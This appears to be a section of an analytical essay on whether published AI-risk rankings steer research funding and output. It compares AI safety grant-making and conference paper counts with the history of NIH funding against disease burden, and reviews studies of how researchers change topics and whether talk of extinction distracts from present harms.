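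These sums don't show how much the world spends on alignment compared with near-term harms. Governments, universities and companies also pay for research on bias, privacy and fraud, often under other names. Coefficient Giving also funds AI work outside alignment. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries.

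In May 2026, Humanity AI made its first pooled grants, giving $8 million to a first group of organisations and setting aside $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and DAIR, which published the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to the pause letter. Another $3 million will pay for discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. Much of this money is for advocacy, journalism and public education, so it will produce fewer conference papers than the same amount spent on machine learning.

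Funders even use the word "security" differently. Humanity AI's examples are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, uses the word mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

### Did the criteria come first?

Coefficient Giving has the strongest claim that its criteria directed its money. It adopted the criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness before it began spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI. This doesn't prove that the criteria caused the spending, because the people who chose them may already have been worried about AI. But a funder that took neglectedness seriously would at some point have to look elsewhere, because each additional dollar achieves less as a problem receives more money. If returns are logarithmic and Coefficient Giving were the only funder, raising its spending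 from $351 million to $1 billion would cut the value of the next dollar by almost two thirds.

Humanity AI's priorities look more like a list of what its members already fund. MacArthur Foundation introduces the ten members as foundations that support the arts, work, democracy, education and security, and the coalition's five priorities are almost the same. This is reasonable, since a foundation that has funded education for decades knows whom to fund there. But it means the topics probably came from the foundations' existing programmes, not from a comparison that found loss of control less important than job loss.

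Other lists respond to events. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to drive investment in safety research. It updates the 2025 edition to reflect developments such as the wider use of AI agents and the growth of misuse. Companies were already selling agents by then, so if research on agents grows in 2027, the list and the products will both be possible causes.

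One way to look for an effect is to compare a ranking with what researchers publish. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed ranked weapons tests, deception tests and the monitoring of AI agents near the top. But of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, only 3 were on biological risk, 34 on deception and 53 on monitoring, while 657 were on interpretability. Most of those papers came out before the survey or soon after it, so it had little chance to influence them. The counts also leave out many dangerous-capability tests, which companies publish in their own safety documents, and some results on weapons that are too risky to publish. Still, researchers at these conferences clearly weren't following a ranking like this one.

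Most people who write AI safety papers don't work for the organisations that produce risk rankings. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period. The true figures are somewhat higher because the search missed some links, and a funder may have paid for early work that later drew in other researchers. But most of the recent growth came from people without such links.

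### Other explanations

Commercial need explains part of the pattern well. Hallucinations and coding errors annoy paying customers, and about 16 in every 1,000 company papers in Strauss and colleagues' collection dealt with them, compared with 8 in every 1,000 university papers. Misinformation mostly hurts people other than the customer, and it was covered in 5 in every 1,000 company papers and 15 in every 1,000 university papers. Alignment also fits this explanation, because a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell.

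Universities also published little about deployed systems, although they have less to sell, so ease of measurement is a better explanation for them. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models reply and what goes wrong, and they have legal and commercial reasons to keep these private. An academic can study a downloadable model's inner workings without anyone's permission, but can't easily find out how a popular chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open such records to accredited researchers, with legal protection for both sides. If they are right about the cause, opening the records would do more for research on near-term harms than ranking those harms higher.

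Strauss and colleagues also blame an ideology of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. This ideology may have influenced how companies frame their work, but it doesn't explain the details of what they study very well. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents, a subject that anyone worried about loss of control should care about.

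Public alarm is the weakest of these explanations for what researchers publish. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, based on message tests, that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about harms close to their own lives, such as losing a job, strained relationships or poor mental health. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on chatbot relationships, which would be a busy field if researchers followed public concern. Alarm may matter more to funders. The Mellon Foundation cites a survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

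Safety's share of conference papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, but the timing alone can't show whether rankings caused the increase. In the preceding two years, ChatGPT had come out, companies had released capable models for anyone to download, and the pause letter had led newspapers to cover extinction risk. All of these could have contributed. Commercial need and the sudden supply of models to experiment on probably accounted for most of the increase, because they affected thousands of researchers who had never applied to a safety funder.

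### What happened with medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers a better test, because researchers can measure both the money and the harm. They usually measure the harm in disability-adjusted life years, the years of healthy life that people lose to disability or early death.

In 1996, disease burden accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in NIH funding among 29 conditions. Two years later, the Institute of Medicine, which Congress had asked for a review, recommended giving burden more weight. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis for 2006 and got 33 per cent. With only 29 conditions, the fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign that burden had gained the weight the Institute recommended. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden would predict, and depression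 $719 million less.

Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, found out what predicts the money better. For 46 diseases, they compared several explanations of NIH funding in 2019:

| Explanation | Share of the variation in 2019 funding |
|---|---|
| Disease burden in 2019 | 29% |
| Health care spending on the disease in 2016 | 25% |
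| NIH funding for the disease in 2008 | 88% |
| All of these, plus disease burden in 2008 | 89% |

Adding a disease's burden barely improved predictions of its NIH funding that were based on its funding eleven years earlier. Changes in burden and changes in funding were also nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. The share of the national burden due to drug use disorders rose by 58 per cent, while funding for them rose by 25 per cent.

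Burden may have mattered earlier. If officials took it into account decades ago, the 2008 budget already reflects it. A disease may also deserve steady funding if scientists keep making progress on it. But Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the relative chances of a breakthrough in each disease stayed the same for so long. They think the most important reason for the steady funding may be that people who have built their careers on particular diseases argue for keeping the money there.

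The measured match between funding and disease burden depends on the method. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, used plain percentages, whereas the other two teams used logarithms, which keep a few extreme diseases from dominating the result. With plain percentages, burden explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in funding in 2019, even with AIDS excluded. All three teams agree that the match has not improved.

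Research funding can't be expected to match disease burden exactly. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* explains that NIH also considers scientific opportunity, the balance of its portfolio and its budget. AIDS research has also helped produce treatments for hepatitis C, a benefit that isn't counted when AIDS funding is compared only with the burden of AIDS. Earlier spending may also have reduced the harm AIDS causes today, as it may have for water pollution, which EPA ranked low.

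### When priorities do move money

Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias is the main exception to NIH's inertia. Adjusted for inflation, it rose from $530 million in 2008 to almost $2.4 billion in 2019, while dementia's share of the disease burden barely changed. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the increase to Congress, which set aside extra money for Alzheimer's research. They also report that some researchers added a mention of Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it. AI funders face the same risk. A sudden billion dollars for alignment will produce many papers with "alignment" in the title, including some that would have been written anyway under another name.

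Exclusion criteria can change research even faster than new funding. BioCentury's *Alzheimer’s research pulled into political crossfire as NIH cuts accelerate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration ended a first wave of NIH grants with the help of automated keyword filters, aimed at subjects such as diversity and COVID-19. Cuts then reached Alzheimer's projects with no direct link to these subjects. According to The Week's *DEI clashes lead to funding cuts for Alzheimer’s research* (2026), new Alzheimer's grants fell from 369 in 2024 to 177 in 2025. The filters can't account for the whole fall, but they helped end grants within weeks, while a recommendation to give disease burden more weight changed little in eight years.

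For AI, this suggests paying more attention to which topics a remit excludes than to how it ranks the rest. The UK and American institutes' decisions to stop working on bias are likely to matter more than whether a panel ranks bias fourth or eighth.

It also suggests that early budgets last. AI has no agreed measure of burden that could embarrass funders into changing course, so they could keep the split they choose now for a decade out of habit. Private foundations can move faster than NIH, though, as Coefficient Giving's budget shows.

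### Why researchers stay with their subjects

Scientists are also slow to change topics for money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how they respond when NIH invites applications on a specific topic, and found that it took substantial funding to move a scientist even slightly away from their current work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that similarity to a scientist's earlier work influenced whether they applied far more than the money on offer did. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

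A funder who announces that loss of control is the top priority should expect applications mainly from people who already work on something close to it. Machine learning researchers who test models for errors can start testing them for deception fairly easily, but a sociologist who studies hiring can't. This may be why the safety topics with the most conference papers, such as interpretability and resistance to attack, are close to older branches of machine learning.

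Targeted calls can still be worthwhile. Myers found that they seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. Funders can also pay to train new researchers, who don't have to leave an established subject. Coefficient Giving does this, but the results take years to show up in publication counts.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

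Critics of existential risk research often say it draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years or how much they would matter.

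The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

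In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. A small distraction effect remains possible, but Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence against a large one, at least straight after people read a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect.

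### Competition for grants and staff

People in these experiments could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a grant panel that funds work on one has less money left for the other. The critics could therefore be right about research even if they are wrong about public concern.

The totals are some evidence that safety hasn't crowded out other AI research. Humanity AI announced its $500 million in October 2025, the same year Coefficient Giving more than doubled its spending on AI safety. The attention to extinction may even have helped raise money for other AI problems. The machine learning conferences have also grown so much that safety papers didn't have to displace any others. They accepted 2,692 papers on subjects other than safety in 2019 and 11,505 in 2025. And if changing subject is as costly as Myers found, alignment grants will draw few established researchers away from studying bias.

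The critics have a stronger case within a single organisation, because a company's safety team has a fixed number of people in any one year. Companies' published work on bias faded as their work on alignment and testing grew. This could mean that the newer work displaced research on bias, or that companies kept studying bias but stopped publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company didn't want to help competitors.

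The two fields probably compete most for newcomers, since a doctoral student can choose either one and will notice which has scholarships. Paper counts and public opinion surveys can't show what these students would otherwise have done. A funder could find out by tracking applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed an alignment grant. If many of the unsuccessful applicants went on to study bias or fraud, the grants would be drawing people away from near-term harms. The Alignment Project turned down most of its applicants, so it already has a list of people to track.
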